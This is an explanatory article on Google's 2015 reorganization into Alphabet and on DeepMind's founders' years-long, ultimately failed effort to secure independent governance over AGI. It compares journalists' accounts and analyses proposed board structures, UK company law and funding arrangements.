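# Google's 2015 reorganization into Alphabet and DeepMind's attempt to become independent

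## DeepMind's sale to Google and the creation of Alphabet

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in January 2014. In August 2015 Google announced that it would place itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, alongside a group of smaller businesses with their own chief executives. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to regain some of the independence they had given up in the sale, and for more than five years they negotiated to make DeepMind a separate company with outside directors. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive from 2015, opposed the plan, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

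DeepMind and Google were arguing over control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, and building it is DeepMind's stated goal. DeepMind's founders did not want any single corporation to control such a system, including Google, which was paying for the research.

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from three journalists. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the magazine *1843*, revealed a contract about the control of AGI. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) tells the story of DeepMind alongside its rival OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Hodson and Olson relied heavily on anonymous insiders, and the three accounts conflict in places, sometimes on important dates. The creation of Alphabet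 is much better documented because a listed company has to file the details with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

### The founders and the sale

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He met Shane Legg there, a New Zealander who was already preoccupied with AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was a friend from Hassabis's youth. Hodson reports that Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The company raised £2 million early on, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel.

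DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward when it does well. Its best-known early program taught itself to play the Atari game Breakout. The founders showed it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, when he came to London to discuss a purchase. Legg described how the same method might one day train a household robot or a system that had mastered English. Page, whose father had been a computer scientist working on AI, was easily persuaded.

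The founders' reasons for selling are less obvious. Hodson writes that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. Olson told the podcast *Keen On America* in November 2024 that DeepMind was struggling to keep its engineers because Facebook, Google and Microsoft were offering them two or three times their salaries. Both accounts can be true, since a company may have enough money for its current payroll and still be outbid for its staff. According to Olson, Hassabis also feared that if DeepMind turned Google down, Google would hire away the staff or build AGI by itself. Former colleagues remember Hassabis expecting AGI within about five years, after which, on this view, money would hardly matter. Someone who believed that would care more about controlling the technology than owning the shares.

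Hodson puts the price Google paid for DeepMind at $600 million, and Olson puts it at $650 million. Facebook had offered more ($800 million, according to Olson), but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board with legal control over AGI. If that is right, DeepMind's founders gave up at least $150 million by insisting on the board, which suggests they were serious about it.

They also got Google to agree that DeepMind would stay in London, as Hassabis had always insisted, and operate as a separate entity while using Google's money and computers. Google also accepted a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology, from autonomous drones and weapons to help for soldiers in the field. But by 2026, according to Alex Turner, who had tried to prevent it, Google had agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on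 the new coming age* (2026), a commentary that covers Turner's resignation, treats this agreement as a breach of the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind.

### The ethics board

The most ambitious term concerned AGI. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior barristers in London. It put any core AGI technology DeepMind might create under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, so Google could not take over that technology unilaterally. Hodson's source, a person familiar with the transaction, considered the agreement solid legal protection rather than a courtesy from Google. A second source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

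Olson gives a very different account of the board, saying on *Keen On America* that it "never actually happened". The book says more precisely that the board met once, at the California headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and that Google then abandoned it. According to Olson, the three founders attended with Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Page, Pichai and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, represented Google. The others were the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral work, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

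According to Olson, the meeting went well, and the founders were surprised when Google told them soon afterwards that it no longer wanted the board. Google said that some members had conflicts of interest, such as Musk's plan to support AI projects outside DeepMind, and that the board was legally unworkable. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for the board, was furious. Some of the people chosen for it found the reasons absurd and suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a lucrative technology.

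Mallaby also describes a single meeting at SpaceX, but he treats the meeting itself as a failure and dates it to August 2015. Olson puts it about a year after the sale, which would be early 2015. The difference affects how seriously to take Google's complaint about Musk. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that someone ought to build AGI before Google did. A month later Altman proposed a new laboratory to do this, and Musk agreed. The laboratory became OpenAI, which opened in December 2015, with Hoffman also pledging money. If the SpaceX meeting took place in August, Musk was already helping to plan a competitor when he heard DeepMind's plans. Hassabis came to see it that way. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's book quotes a passage on Hassabis's anger at Musk and Hoffman, who had come as invited guests and then "used what they had heard to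 double-cross him". If Mallaby's date is right, Google had at least one respectable reason to disband that group. It could have appointed other people instead, but none of the accounts describes it doing so.

The board that Hodson describes as having legal powers is probably the same one that Olson says never came into being. Hodson's evidence is mainly about a contract, and a contract can remain in force while the panel it provides for does nothing. This contract dealt with a technology that nobody had yet built, so the panel had nothing to rule on. The claim that the founders were sitting on the board in 2019 is harder to reconcile with the other two accounts, and it rests on one anonymous source. Most likely, the founders had a signed promise about AGI but no working institution to carry it out, which would also explain why they kept looking for a stronger arrangement.

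### How Google became Alphabet

Page announced the new company on 10 August 2015 in a public letter, *G is for Google*. Alphabet would be "mostly a collection of companies", with Google by far the largest. Google would keep search, advertising, maps, apps, YouTube, Android and the computing infrastructure behind them, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Google will become part of a collection of companies called Alphabet* (Higginbotham, 2015). Businesses further from the internet would have their own managers. These businesses included Calico, which studied ageing; the thermostat maker Nest; the broadband service Fiber; two investment arms; and the research laboratory X.

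The reorganization took legal effect on 2 October 2015, and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2015) describes how it worked. Alphabet was at first a subsidiary of Google and had its own subsidiary, Maple Technologies. Maple merged into Google, which survived as a company owned entirely by Alphabet. Each Google share automatically became one Alphabet share of the same class, with the same rights. Delaware law lets a company create a holding company in this way without a shareholder vote. Alphabet's shares kept Google's ticker symbols, GOOG and GOOGL.

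Very little else changed that day. Alphabet had the same eleven directors as Google and, taken as a whole, the same assets and businesses. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chairman, Eric Schmidt, signed new versions of agreements that limited their ability to sell stock without giving up votes. Page became chief executive of Alphabet and Brin its president, and Pichai took over Google. Ruth Porat served as chief financial officer of both companies.

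Page wrote in his letter that each business would have a strong chief executive, whom he and Brin would choose and whose pay they would set. The two founders would also "rigorously handle capital allocation". A chief executive in Alphabet could therefore run a company from day to day but had to get its budget from Page and Brin.

From the fourth quarter of 2015, Alphabet reported Google's results separately and combined those of its smaller businesses under the heading Other Bets. None of these businesses was large enough to require a separate entry. Other Bets had revenue of $448 million in 2015, compared with $74.5 billion for Google, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2015). Investors could now see how the smaller businesses were doing as a group, but not how much each one, such as Calico or Nest, contributed. The filing lists seven businesses within Other Bets, not including DeepMind,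 and then adds "other initiatives".

Page presented the reorganization mainly as a matter of management. He wrote in the letter that the company was doing well but could be "cleaner and more accountable", and that unrelated businesses would do better if they ran independently. He also wrote that putting Pichai in charge of Google would free him to start new things. *Google founder hopes Alphabet spells innovation* (Liedtke, 2015) reports that Page made a similar case to an audience in San Francisco that November, arguing that engineers and scientists needed independence to develop products that had little to do with search or advertising.

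Olson argues that Google also had a financial motive, which was to lift a stagnant share price. Wall Street analysts had little enthusiasm for its unprofitable side projects, and moving them out of Google's accounts would show how well the advertising business was doing. Google did little to hide this motive. Page promised separate accounts in the original letter, and Bloomberg's *Google creates new company called Alphabet* (2015) reported on the day of the announcement that investors would get a better view of the newer ventures. The two motives were reasonably compatible, but neither had anything to do with limiting the parent's power over a technology, which was what DeepMind's founders wanted.

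### Separate management and legal independence

Page's letter offered less than the word "independence" might suggest. A business can have its own chief executive, brand and accounts and still be a department of its parent. It can also become a separate company that signs contracts and employs people in its own name. Even then, a parent that owns all the shares keeps ultimate control, because it can normally replace the directors.

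Alphabet planned to turn its divisions into wholly owned subsidiaries once the holding company existed, as Telecompaper's *Google formally becomes Alphabet, on the inside* (2015) reported. Verily, the life sciences business, became a separate company that Alphabet still controlled. Even a business that brought in outside investors would stay under Alphabet's control as long as Alphabet kept most of the votes.

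Moving out of Google to sit directly under Alphabet would have given DeepMind's founders limited protection. They would have answered to Page, who shared their interest in AGI and trusted Hassabis, and they would have been further from the managers of the advertising business. But this protection depended on Page staying in the job, and nothing in the structure stopped Alphabet from taking control of AGI once DeepMind had built it. To prevent that, the founders needed either the ethics board or a different kind of company.

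### The offer to DeepMind

Google raised the possibility of a separate DeepMind, but the accounts disagree about when and why. Mallaby traces the idea to a conversation with Don Harrison, who ran Google's acquisitions, shortly before the SpaceX meeting. Olson says the first offer came after that meeting, as a consolation for the lost ethics board. Google's executives told DeepMind's founders, who did not yet know about Alphabet, that a coming reorganization would let units operate autonomously. Such a unit would have its own budget, accounts and board, and might take outside investment.

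If Olson is right, Google withdrew one safeguard, the board, and offered the spin-out as a replacement, so the founders had reason to think they were owed it. In Mallaby's chronology, the founders already had the prospect of a spin-out when they met at SpaceX. Google had not yet abandoned the board by then, so the offer cannot have begun as compensation for losing it.

Olson's dates are also hard to reconcile. Olson writes that the founders spent eighteen months returning to Page and other executives to ask what an autonomous unit would be, and that Google then announced Alphabet without any plan for DeepMind's legal independence. But the announcement came only about eighteen months after the sale, so the discussions could not all have taken place between the meeting held a year after the sale and the announcement. Either they began well before the ethics board collapsed, which would bring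 Olson's account closer to Mallaby's, or they continued after Alphabet was announced.

According to Olson, a more definite proposal came more than two years after the sale, so in 2016 at the earliest. DeepMind would stop being an "autonomous unit" and become an "Alphabet company" with its own profit and loss account. The founders took the proposal seriously, and Suleyman set up a division, DeepMind Applied, to show that the laboratory's methods could earn money in fields such as health care and energy.

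As an Alphabet company, DeepMind would have had a profit and loss account showing how far it was from supporting itself, but it would have remained just as dependent on Alphabet. Hodson found that in 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Its income from Alphabet depended on sister companies wanting its work, and Alphabet would have to keep covering its losses. The proposal also left open who would appoint DeepMind's directors and who would have the final say on AGI. The founders' own answer was a nine-member board with only three seats for Alphabet.

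## The company structures DeepMind proposed

### The nine-seat board

The 3-3-3 board would have governed the Alphabet company that Google had already offered. Alphabet would still own DeepMind and cover its losses, but it would fill only three of the nine seats. DeepMind would fill three, and independent directors would hold the other three. Olson's *Supremacy* lists Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for DeepMind; Page, Brin and Pichai for Alphabet; and three independent commercial directors. The board would decide by majority.

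Suppose Google wanted to put a new DeepMind system into a product and the founders thought it unsafe. Alphabet and the founders would each have three of the nine votes, so either side would need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. If one independent abstained and the other two split, the vote would be tied at four each. Under the standard articles for British private companies, the chair of the meeting would then have a casting vote, so the choice of chair could decide the outcome.

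This arithmetic assumes that each group would vote together, which was far from certain. Hassabis and Suleyman disagreed about how to keep advanced AI safe. According to Olson, Hassabis planned to stop improving DeepMind's models as they neared AGI and call in the world's best scientists and mathematicians, such as Terence Tao, to work out how to control them. Suleyman thought this relied too much on theory and wanted people to govern the technology. If one founder sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would need the vote of only one independent. Page trusted Hassabis, and if Page voted with the founders, they would also need only one independent.

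The most important question was therefore who would appoint the independent directors and who could dismiss them, because a director who needed Alphabet's approval to stay on the board would be a weak check on Alphabet.

### What the votes were worth if Alphabet owned the shares

DeepMind is a British company, and British law gives shareholders a great deal of power over directors. Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, they can remove a director at any time and for any reason by an ordinary resolution, which needs more than half of the votes cast. They can do this whatever the director's contract with the company says, though the director may be entitled to compensation. The shareholders must give 28 days' notice, and the director can argue against removal.

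An owner with all the shares could therefore lose a board vote by five to four and replace the independent directors about a month later. It might be able to act sooner by appointing more directors, unless the articles of association (the company's internal rules) fixed the number of directors and reserved the seats.

The public register at Companies House lists DeepMind Holdings as DeepMind's controlling owner from November 2019, with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. It also lists a "Regional Controller" with an address in Dublin among the directors of DeepMind Holdings. A holding company within the Alphabet group could therefore legally replace DeepMind's board during the later negotiations, when the founders were asking for a board that Alphabet could not dominate.

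To protect the nine seats, the founders would have needed to write the appointment rights into DeepMind's articles, so that each side chose its own directors and neither could choose the independents alone. But shareholders with 75% of the votes can normally change the articles. A company can make particular articles harder to change, which lawyers call entrenchment, but even an entrenched article can be changed if all the shareholders agree. If Alphabet were the only shareholder, it could change an entrenched article on its own.

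Someone else would therefore have to hold a share. A trust, for example, could own a special share, and the articles could require the trust's consent for any change to the board. The articles could also give that share enough extra votes to defeat a motion to remove an independent director. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a similar device in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), in which a director's shares carried three times their usual votes on a motion to dismiss him. Alphabet could also agree with the trust not to use its votes against the independent directors. These terms could have made the 3-3-3 board a real limit on Alphabet, which could otherwise have removed the independent directors whenever it wanted.

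Section 172 of the same Act also requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members. In a wholly owned subsidiary, the only member is the parent. If the company has other purposes, the directors must pursue those instead or as well. A public mission written into the articles, unlike a mission statement on a website, would have given an independent director a legal reason to vote against Alphabet's commercial interest.

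### The global interest company

The founders' more radical idea was to do without a controlling shareholder. They considered turning DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British charities and membership bodies use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. In most other respects it is an ordinary company that can employ people, own patents, borrow money, sign contracts and make a profit.

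A company limited by guarantee cannot sell shares, so DeepMind could not have raised money from investors in return for a stake or offered its researchers stock. Being unable to offer stock would have been awkward in a field where Google and Facebook paid partly in shares. British government guidance describes most guarantee companies as not-for-profit businesses that put their earnings back into their work, but the form does not require this. Profits can be paid to members unless the company's articles forbid it. Members can normally change the articles and remove directors, just as shareholders can, so a guarantee company with Alphabet as its only member would have been no more independent than a subsidiary.

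The founders called their version a "global interest company". British law had no such form, but the name recalls the community interest company. Since 2005, that form has had statutory limits on distributing its assets and a regulator to enforce them. The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to work out the details, and consulted a leading commercial lawyer who had worked on deals for Shell and Vodafone. According to Olson, they wanted the company to be something like a division of the United Nations and to manage AI openly and for everyone's benefit.

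In this version, the nine directors would run the company, while a separate board of six independent trustees would make sure that it kept to its social and ethical mission. The trustees' names and decisions would be public. The founders approached Barack Obama, as well as a former head of the CIA and a former US vice-president, whom Olson named as Al Gore on Keen On America. A source told Olson that several of the people they asked had accepted. The founders may have wanted such people partly because they would have been hard to dismiss quietly.

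It is less clear who would have owned the company. Olson says the founders told staff that DeepMind would be a non-profit and that Google would own some of the shares, but a company limited by guarantee has no shares. The founders may have intended a guarantee company to hold the controlling stake in an ordinary company, with Alphabet holding the rest. Or they may have been considering alternatives. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes Olson's 2021 reporting for *The Wall Street Journal*, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups as separate options. In either case, the founders would have had to specify which decisions Alphabet's stake allowed it to make.

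Google would get an exclusive licence to the AI advances that DeepMind made to improve Google's search engine. Most of DeepMind's money and staff would go to its social mission of working on new drugs, health care and climate change. This division is workable for a ranking algorithm, which has little use outside search, but much harder to apply to AGI. AGI could improve a search engine too, so unless the contract dealt with it separately, Google could argue that the licence covered the technology the founders were trying to keep from it.

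Suleyman wanted the restrictions on Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor the other managers could explain how they would be enforced. Employees wondered whether DeepMind could sue if Google later used its AI for military purposes, and nobody could tell them. DeepMind asked staff to draft rules against using its AI to violate human rights or for other bad purposes, without settling what counted as bad.

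A subsidiary can in principle sue its parent for breaking a licence, but the parent can replace the subsidiary's directors before they sue. An independent DeepMind could at least have gone to court, though it would still have needed a contract clear enough for a judge to apply and enough money to continue if its main backer stopped funding it in response.

### Pichai's split

Pichai proposed dividing DeepMind in two. DeepMind Applied, Suleyman's product division, would move into Google. The research laboratory would become a separate company, tied to Google by a licence for its technology.

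This had obvious attractions for Google, which would take full ownership of the products, appoint the people who ran them and use future research under the licence. It could also be more flexible about who sat on the research company's board, because it would no longer need a majority there to obtain the technology.

The founders would have got a separate company for AGI research, which was what they cared about most. But that company would have lost the division that was supposed to make DeepMind self-supporting, and would have depended on Google's payments for nearly all of its income. Google would therefore have had a lot of influence over it even without appointing any directors. Calling the company "separate" also left open who would own its shares. If Alphabet owned them, it could still have removed the directors. Otherwise, the founders' control over AGI would have depended on the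 licence, including whether it covered AGI at all and whether Google would lose its rights by breaking the rules.

### Paying for an independent DeepMind

DeepMind would have had little independence under any of these structures if it could not pay its staff. The founders hoped that health software would bring in revenue, but it was far from doing so. DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury in blood tests. It used a standard National Health Service (NHS) algorithm rather than AI. In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outside reviewers, reported that one hospital trust was using the app for kidney injury and that several others would adopt it that year.

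DeepMind (2018) responded that it was still working on its longer-term business model and was not charging for the early stages of its work. It wanted to link at least part of its charges to the benefits it delivered, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*. By then about 100 of its employees worked only on health. DeepMind also had a financial trading project, but disbanded it without turning it into a business.

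Work for Google was a more promising source of income. About twenty researchers in a team called DeepMind for Google worked on improving YouTube recommendations and Google's ad targeting. A source familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to credit DeepMind with half the money these improvements made. That might have become a large sum, given the size of Google's advertising business. But it would have tied DeepMind's income to the company it was trying to leave, and given it a reason to work on advertising instead of drugs or the climate.

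The founders also sought pledges from outside backers for the guarantee company. Donors were the natural source of funding because the company would have no shares to sell, and their money would have made DeepMind less dependent on Alphabet.

Google offered by far the largest sum. Olson told Keen On America that Google had signed a term sheet agreeing to fund the new organization with $15 billion over ten years, "as a kind of endowment". She writes in the book that Hassabis liked to tell colleagues that Pichai had signed it personally.

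The $15 billion grant would have averaged $1.5 billion a year. That is about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss of £282 million (about $363 million at that year's average exchange rate) and about two and a half times its 2019 loss of £477 million (about $609 million). Even without its income from other Alphabet companies, DeepMind would have needed only about $433 million in 2017.

The grant was generous by the standards of the time, but DeepMind's losses were growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, they would have passed $1.5 billion in 2023, well before the ten years were up. DeepMind also used Google's computers, and if it had to start paying for them, some of the grant would have gone back to Google.

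The word "endowment" also makes the funding sound a little more secure than it would have been. A university already has the money in its endowment, while DeepMind would have relied on Google's promise to make payments for ten years. A term sheet does not usually bind the parties to complete a deal. A final contract could have made the payments compulsory or put much of the money in a trust at the start. Otherwise, whoever ran Google in year six would have had considerable power over a supposedly independent board.

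### The case for and against outside directors

There was also a basic objection to the independent directors themselves. Well-known outsiders have reputations to protect, and they do not lose money if a product fails. They may vote for whatever looks principled in the newspapers, or resign publicly when the company most needs them. DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel, which Brin was critical of, is a useful test case because it was the closest thing DeepMind had to the outside scrutiny its founders were proposing.

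DeepMind set up the panel in 2016 to examine its work with the NHS. Its nine unpaid members included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that members signed no secrecy agreements, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and had £50,000 a year to spend on staff and outside experts of their choosing. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Suleyman, who had not known any of the members beforehand, wrote in the first report that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us".

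The panel publicly criticized both DeepMind and its parent. Huppert warned in 2018 that Alphabet might push DeepMind to use its access to data to make monopoly profits, according to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*. He wanted DeepMind to commit to being either a non-profit or a business that made only a reasonable profit. The panel's second report set out twelve principles, including that a health technology company should not extract excessive profits from the public sector. One of Alphabet's founders might understandably find this irritating, because the panel was asking DeepMind to limit its earnings from the business that was supposed to help pay for its independence.

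Huppert argued that DeepMind needed the criticism. In the first report, he wrote that a company so close to Google had to meet a higher standard, and that its work would be "in vain" if the public did not trust it. Recent events supported him. Two days before the report came out, Britain's privacy regulator had found that the Royal Free hospital trust's transfer of 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind broke data protection law. Huppert had reason to worry about public opinion, because it could sink the business. Hetan Shah, the executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should copy the panel.

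But the panel could only investigate, publish and recommend. Its terms did not allow it to stop a project or overrule a manager, and one member who left complained that it had too little power. It may also have struggled with the technical side. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that, at the launch of the first report, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. Brin's objection and the departing member's complaint suggest different remedies. If outsiders care too much about appearances, a company should give them less say. But if they can only affect a decision by embarrassing the company, a vote might make them less concerned with publicity, because they would share responsibility for the result.

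Google's own experiment in 2019 was much less successful. The company appointed an outside council to advise on AI ethics and abolished it little more than a week later. South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board* reported that employees had campaigned against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that another member had already resigned. The council also included a drone company executive, which had revived worries about military work. A Google spokesperson said the council "can't function as we wanted", according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

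The episode supports the view that prominent outsiders bring trouble, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave as directors, since the council collapsed before doing any real work. It also shows how easily Google could abolish a body that existed only with its permission, which is a good argument for putting the independents' powers in a company's articles.

Even strong legal powers may not be enough, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023, after DeepMind's talks had ended. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and did not answer to shareholders. It dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors who had removed him.

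Critics of outside directors can point to how poorly the board explained such a drastic decision. Defenders can reply that the directors used exactly the power they had been given, and lost because the staff and funders opposed them. DeepMind's independent directors would have been in a similar position if they had tried to keep AGI from Google. They might have won the vote, but Google would still have supplied most of the money and computers.

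## How the talks ran from 2015 to 2021 and why they failed

DeepMind's founders and Google negotiated over these plans under the code name Project Mario. Mallaby's book gives the more detailed chronology, in which the two sides repeatedly came close to agreement from 2016 onwards. Olson describes one main agreement, which Google later withdrew. The founders almost certainly tried to separate DeepMind from Google. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he worked for several years to spin DeepMind off, or at least to have it operate independently.

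### Page's support and the first term sheet

Page was the founders' most important ally at Google. Olson told Keen On America that Page gave DeepMind a lot of freedom and believed in mind uploading, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. With Page's support, the talks produced a term sheet in 2016.

That November, Pichai and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, objected. The two sides held more meetings in January 2017 but did not reach a final agreement.

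Page could probably have overruled both men, since he and Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes. But he had put Pichai in charge of Google so that he could spend less time running it, and Google brought in nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. *Book review*, the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, mentions significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. The reviewer has the impression that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did, but were not active enough in the company to offset his shorter-term focus.

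Olson describes a similar setback without giving a date. Google told the founders that it was dropping the plan to make DeepMind an Alphabet company because AI and DeepMind had become too important to Google's business. Its executives then offered a compromise in which DeepMind would partly separate and have its own trustees, while Alphabet would keep a stake. This may be the November 2016 dispute as DeepMind's staff heard about it.

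DeepMind's success made it harder for it to leave Google. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, at the board game Go. Google had largely withdrawn from China in 2010 and wanted to return, and its executives thought a match there would help. According to Olson, Hassabis was uneasy about playing Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, because a win would look like a machine crushing another human and a loss would undo the publicity from the Lee match.

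Hassabis suggested to Pichai that DeepMind use the match to test a new version of AlphaGo, and present it that way. The new version ran on a single computer with a Google chip. Pichai agreed. AlphaGo won all three games in Wuzhen in May 2017, but hardly anyone in China saw them because the authorities blocked the broadcast. Schmidt used his time on stage to promote TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The match did not get Google back into China, but it showed that DeepMind was useful to Google for much more than its research papers.

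### The announcement at Aviemore

In June 2017 the founders took DeepMind's staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them the laboratory would become a global interest company. Mallaby puts the number of staff at about 500. Olson says there were more than 300 and dates the trip to May, a few weeks after the match in Wuzhen. But that match ended on 27 May, so June is more likely.

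People who were there told Olson that the staff loved the idea. Employees would keep the salaries and perks of a technology company while working for an organization with a public mission. The founders said the separation would be complete by September.

The founders took a risk by announcing a deal that Google had not finally accepted. The announcement put some pressure on Google, which would disappoint hundreds of scientists if it refused. But the founders had also promised their staff something they could not deliver without Google's agreement. Ten days later Google replied with a heavily marked-up version of the terms.

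Hassabis and Suleyman told employees not to discuss the plan, even inside the company. Staff sometimes had to call it "watermelon" or use encrypted messaging apps such as Signal. Some managers advised them to avoid Gmail, presumably because DeepMind was negotiating with Google. Many researchers thought the secrecy reflected a fear that someone would misuse their technology.

They had more reason to worry when they learned about Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked on the programme but let the contract lapse because its employees protested. Meanwhile, Hassabis and other managers kept telling staff that the separation was six months away. Each time six months passed without a separation, more of the engineers doubted that it would ever happen.

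### The second term sheet

The talks recovered in early 2018, with a presentation to Alphabet's board and a second term sheet. A deal of this size would have needed the board's approval. Its members had to act in the interests of Alphabet's shareholders, so they would have had to justify giving up control of the company's best-known laboratory and then funding it for ten years.

Management changes in April upset this agreement too. John Giannandrea, who had run both search and AI at Google, left for Apple, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, took charge of AI. When a term sheet is not binding, new managers can reopen terms their predecessors accepted.

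The founders then lost two people they needed. DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management role in 2019 after a lawyer investigated allegations of bullying, according to Keen On America, and he later became a vice-president at Google. In December 2019 Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet, and Pichai took over while remaining chief executive of Google. Drummond, one of the plan's two main opponents, left early in 2020, but the other, Pichai, was by then running the whole group.

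### How the talks ended

Olson told Keen On America that Google's executives informed Hassabis during the pandemic that they would not let DeepMind go and would draw it in "even tighter". She assumed Pichai had delivered the news but did not know. She was also unsure whether Hassabis told the staff in April 2020 or April 2021.

Olson's own earlier reporting establishes that DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks had failed. She broke the story in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarized her report at the time and dated the announcement to "late last month". Most of the staff were very disappointed, Olson said in the interview.

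The *Journal* also reported that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. The board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. The founders had wanted independent outsiders to hold the deciding votes.

### What each side could do without a deal

DeepMind's strongest advantage in the talks was its staff. Google owned the company but could not make its scientists stay, and it would have struggled to replace them. If most had followed Hassabis out, Google would have kept the existing software but lost the people best able to improve it. OpenAI's employees had similar power in 2023, when their threat to resign helped bring back Altman.

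The founders also planned to raise $5 billion outside Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to release DeepMind. Hoffman was a surprising ally, given how angry Hassabis had been about Hoffman's part in founding OpenAI. Hoffman also joined the board of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors, in 2017.

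Hoffman's pledge would still have left DeepMind to find another $4 billion, and pledges are not always paid in full. OpenAI had started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Hoffman, Musk and others, but Olson reports that only a small part of it arrived in the first few years. At the rate DeepMind's costs were growing, even the full $5 billion would have lasted only about five years from 2018.

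Google had much stronger advantages. Any sale or spin-out needed its consent. DeepMind's employees had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and under British law an employer normally owns the software and inventions its employees create as part of their jobs. A new laboratory that hired the people who built AlphaGo could not have taken the code with them. Google also funded DeepMind and could have offered the scientists large sums to stay.

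The practical and legal risks largely explain why the founders never openly threatened to leave. If they had made the threat and Google had refused to give in, they would have had to start again without their code, their computers or most of the money. They were also senior managers of DeepMind, which Google owned. Recruiting DeepMind's staff for a competitor while still working there could have broken their duties to the company, and an open threat would have been useful evidence in court.

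A threat might also have lost them Page's support. The deal they wanted needed Google's cooperation, since Google was supposed to provide the $15 billion. They had little to gain by making the threat, because Google already knew that good AI researchers could easily find other jobs.

### Google's case

Google argued that the Other Bets were meant for work far from its main business. A company studying ageing or building self-driving cars could leave Google without taking away anything that search needed. AI, however, was central to both search and cloud computing.

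DeepMind's own work was good evidence for this. Its researchers had worked on YouTube and advertising, extended the battery life of Android phones, and cut the energy costs of Google's data centres. A former employee told Olson that about two-thirds of DeepMind's practical projects benefited Google.

Google's other argument to DeepMind, according to The Verge, was that non-profit status made no sense when Google had spent so much on the laboratory. Google could reasonably expect a return after covering years of losses, but it already knew about those losses when it negotiated the term sheets, so they do not explain why it changed its mind. A better explanation is that AI had become much more valuable to Google in the meantime.

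The founders answered both points with the exclusive licence they had offered for Google's search engine. But a licence covers only what the contract describes, and nobody could list in advance everything a research laboratory might discover. Google might have had to bargain with DeepMind for a discovery that its whole business depended on. From Google's point of view, owning the laboratory was much safer, because an owner also gets whatever a contract would leave out.

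### DeepMind's case

The founders did not want any single corporation to control AGI, even one with decent managers, because managers answer to shareholders and can be replaced. After Page left, DeepMind could no longer rely on his goodwill.

Google could reply that it had not abused its position. Olson said on Keen On America that Google had left DeepMind alone to pursue its research for years. After the talks failed, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" and continued to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

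That may well have been true, but the founders worried that once they had built AGI, Google would have far more reason to interfere than it did when DeepMind was building programs to play board games. The talks gave some support to their fears, because Google was willing to discuss letting DeepMind go when AI was a fairly small part of its business, and became less willing as the technology grew more valuable.

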